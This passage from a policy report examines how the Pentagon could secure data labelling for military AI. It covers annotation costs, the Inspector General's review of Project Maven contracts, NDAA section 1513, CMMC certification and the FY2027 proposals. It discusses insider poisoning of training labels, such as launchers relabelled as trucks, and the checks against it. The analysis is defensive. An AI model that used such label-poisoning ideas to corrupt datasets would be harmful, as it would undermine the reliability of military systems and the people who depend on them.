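| Every object once | 1,000,000 | 8,300 | $175,000 |
| Every object three times | 3,000,000 | 25,000 | $525,000 |
| Every object once, "trucks" twice more | 1,100,000 | 9,200 | $192,500 |

The cheaper plan costs an extra $17,500 instead of $350,000 and still provides three opinions on the objects most likely to be mislabelled launchers. It would miss launchers that the first annotator labelled as buildings or never boxed. To look for those, the agency could have someone relabel 500 of the 10,000 image squares from scratch, for about $8,750 in wages.

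These sums leave out payroll taxes, benefits, training, supervisors, software, secure rooms, clearances and the vendor's profit. They also exclude pay for the experts who settle disagreements, the time annotators spend searching squares with nothing in them, and the cost of the extra risk of a leak. Thirty seconds a label may also be too optimistic. Scale's output figures work out to about 72 seconds, which would raise wages to $420,000 for one round of labelling and $1.26 million for three.

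A defence programme could probably afford the extra $350,000 for one dataset. At 25 million labels a year, the average implied by Scale's figures, wages would rise from about $4.4 million to $13.1 million, more than half the price of Maven's bridge year. An agency that needs that many labels has good reason to concentrate its checks on rare and important classes.

### What the Inspector General found at Maven

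Good contract terms achieve little if nobody enforces them. The DoD Inspector General examined how officials monitored four contracts and one cooperative agreement they had awarded for Maven between September 2018 and February 2020. Three contracts went to ECS Federal and one to MORSE Corporation, and the cooperative agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University. All five predated Scale's labelling contract, but an official from the Army Research Laboratory, which later became Scale's customer, helped manage them.

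The evaluators concluded that officials had monitored the work successfully and followed the procurement rules. The officials met contractors every week, reviewed spending and inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing. However, the Maven team had not formally written down its methods, which it had developed itself because existing procedures did not suit fast-moving AI work. The evaluators warned that lapses would become more likely as the programme grew and its staff changed.

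In October 2021 the team supplied a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation. The Inspector General also recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider Maven's methods for wider use. The office agreed to look into it but had not finished when the report came out in January 2022.

The acquisition office also suggested keeping the surveillance plan general and agreeing on specific criteria at the start of each round of development, which at Maven lasted 90 days. This would suit labelling, because an agency could quickly add a pass mark for a new type of drone. It would also give the vendor regular chances to argue for easier tests, so the contract should set a minimum pass mark for the most important classes of object.

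The finding that monitoring worked provides little evidence about the labels, because officials inspected how well the algorithms performed. Such inspections do not reveal mistakes that the training and test labels share.

The report also lists less reassuring earlier findings. In a 2020 audit, the Inspector General found that four parts of the department and two contractors had not consistently used security controls to protect AI data. In 2018, it found that the agency that manages defence contracts had bought $56.4 million of information technology services under contracts with poorly defined or missing work statements. Officials cannot easily reject a batch of labels if the contract sets no standard for it to meet.

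### Section 1513

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the same act as section 1692, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for all the AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework must address supply chain risks, including data poisoning, as well as tampering, theft and accidental exposure. The Secretary must then amend the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

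Section 1513 covers labels because it defines the technology to include the "data used in the development of such system", along with the finished system, its source code and its numerical parameters. A labelled training set clearly fits this definition, and a test set probably does too.

It is less clear which labelling firms would have to comply. The duties apply to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. That probably includes Scale and Enabled Intelligence, since they make or store part of such systems. Subcontractors usually have no agreement with the department, and section 1513 does not mention them, so they will have to comply only if the new contract rule makes prime contractors pass the duties down. The passage on insider threats refers to the department's own workforce, although the framework could also cover a vendor's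 annotators.

Two other instructions may weaken the protection for labels. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems that may interest attackers most. A small model that finds launchers might not count as highly capable, even if it is an attractive target. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the framework or a contract rule. Section 1513 sets no deadline for either, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a progress update to Congress was due. No public copy of the update seems to exist, but the department had to send it only to the congressional defence committees, so it may have met the deadline privately.

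*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt an AI cybersecurity policy and until 31 August 2026 to report on its current practices. The policy must address data leaks and supply chain attacks, but section 1512 does not name data poisoning. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI, but its purpose was to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

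### Cybersecurity certification now

Until the framework appears, the main cybersecurity programme for companies with unclassified defence data is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 covers non-public information that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and has 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, encryption and activity logs.

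Phase I of the programme began in November 2025 and relies mainly on companies assessing themselves. Phase II would have required many companies with CUI to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended Phase II in July 2026 after concerns about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). The suspension did not affect Phase I self-assessments (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026).

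A labelling firm's obligations therefore depend on its data. A firm that labels CUI drone video must meet Level 2 if its contract requires it, but can usually assess itself. A firm that labels commercial photographs of a port may need only Level 1, which applies because the agency's schema and the finished labels are not public. CMMC does not cover classified systems, which have their own rules, and it exempts purchases of off-the-shelf products, which might include a ready-made dataset. Subcontractors that handle protected information must also meet the appropriate level.

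CMMC protects labels mainly against outsiders. Level 2 requires a company to be able to trace actions on its systems to individual users, which would help an agency that wants annotator-level records. But assessors do not check whether labels are correct, so a company could meet all 110 requirements and still deliver a corrupted dataset, such as one that labels launchers as trucks.

The suspension leaves agencies relying more on companies' own accounts of their security, some of which may be too generous. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to companies' difficulty meeting standards that already applied. An agency that sends CUI to a labelling firm could ask for an outside assessment anyway, though this would cost money and might reduce the number of bidders.

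In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Katie Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. In September the Pentagon was studying contractors' suggestions for reform, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. By late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

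### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next defense authorization act could change these rules again. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The House Armed Services Committee's list of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, includes no final compromise between the two.

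Neither version seems to regulate data labelling directly. Labelling does not appear in the section summaries of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which covers the cyber subcommittee's part of the bill, or in the AI section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. The full texts may contain details that the summaries omit, and the final act may differ from both. (The House subcommittee's draft has its own section 1513, on autonomous weapons and other military AI, which is separate from the 2025 law.)

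Several proposals could still affect labellers. The House subcommittee wants a programme to record AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise during development and procurement. If the final definition covers corrupted training data, an agency that found false launcher labels could report them to the programme, and other users of the dataset might learn of the problem. The Senate committee wants security standards for AI agents across the department, which could apply to agents that label data on its networks.

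The Senate committee would also make contractors justify any restrictions they place on technical data. In procurement law, "technical data" covers recorded scientific or technical information, and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes a label such as "truck". An agency would be safer naming the labels and schema in its contract.

An amendment before the House Armed Services Committee would have the Army spend three years testing commercial software that monitors AI systems and their data for corruption or manipulation. Such software might detect that someone changed 60 labels after delivery but, like a file's hash, it would do little to catch labels that were wrong from the start.

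### Rival proposals and the cost of heavier rules

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) argues that much of AI data security can rely on measures that already protect other data against theft and leaks, such as encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring. Sherman recommends that organisations match these measures to each kind of AI data, including training and test data, and identify what the measures don't cover.

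Poisoning is one of the gaps Sherman identifies. Encryption does not protect against an annotator with authorized access, so Sherman recommends filtering the training data for poisoned examples and testing models for backdoors. But section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build on existing standards, including CMMC, as far as it can. If officials mostly extend computer-security rules, they could satisfy much of the law without addressing false labels.

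Sherman's other main proposal for buyers is "Know Your Supplier", modelled on the checks that banks make on their customers. A buyer would find out who produced a dataset, who could add to it and whether a hostile government might influence them. For labelling, this would mean asking about subcontractors, staffing firms and the annotators' locations. Hovde's proposed notices of foreign investment would reveal only part of this, since they concern a firm's owners. Checks on a supplier would not show whether its labels are right, and a trusted firm could still employ a dishonest reviewer.

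ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* defends procurement rules by arguing that they reward vendors for building in security. ARI, the advocacy group where Hovde works, lobbied for the requirements. A bipartisan Senate bill takes a lighter approach. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Limiting the bill to large contractors would spare small labelling firms, but might also leave out the subcontractors that an agency knows least about.

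The main objection to heavier rules is that they slow delivery and favour large firms. Labelling a million objects once would take 100 full-time annotators about two weeks, and labelling them three times would take over six. In wartime, a month's delay in training a model to recognise a new drone could lead to deaths. An agency could reduce the delay by training a first model on provisional labels, while warning its users and holding back part of the payment until the audit is finished.

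Fixed costs are harder on small firms. A hypothetical $200,000 security compliance bill would add 20 per cent to the cost of a $1 million contract but less than 1 per cent to the cost of a $24 million one. The House Armed Services Committee expressed concern that CMMC in its present form raises costs for small contractors and discourages new ones. According to Crowell & Moring, many contractors were not ready for CMMC despite having years to prepare. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposes grants to help small firms pay for Level 2 certification, but these would not shorten the wait for it.

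Enabled Intelligence, a small firm, beat Scale to a contract with strict security requirements, but its win doesn't show how many other small firms never bid. The number of bidders matters for label quality as well as competition, because an agency that wants a different firm to label its test set needs at least two qualified firms.

The objection is strongest against rules that impose the same paperwork on every supplier, whatever data it handles. It is weaker against annotator-level records or a test with 20 known launchers, which add little to a vendor's costs. Section 1513 allows for this distinction, since it directs the Pentagon to tailor requirements to the technology and the task. The launcher test would still take government experts' time, because they have to find and label the launchers before the vendor starts work.
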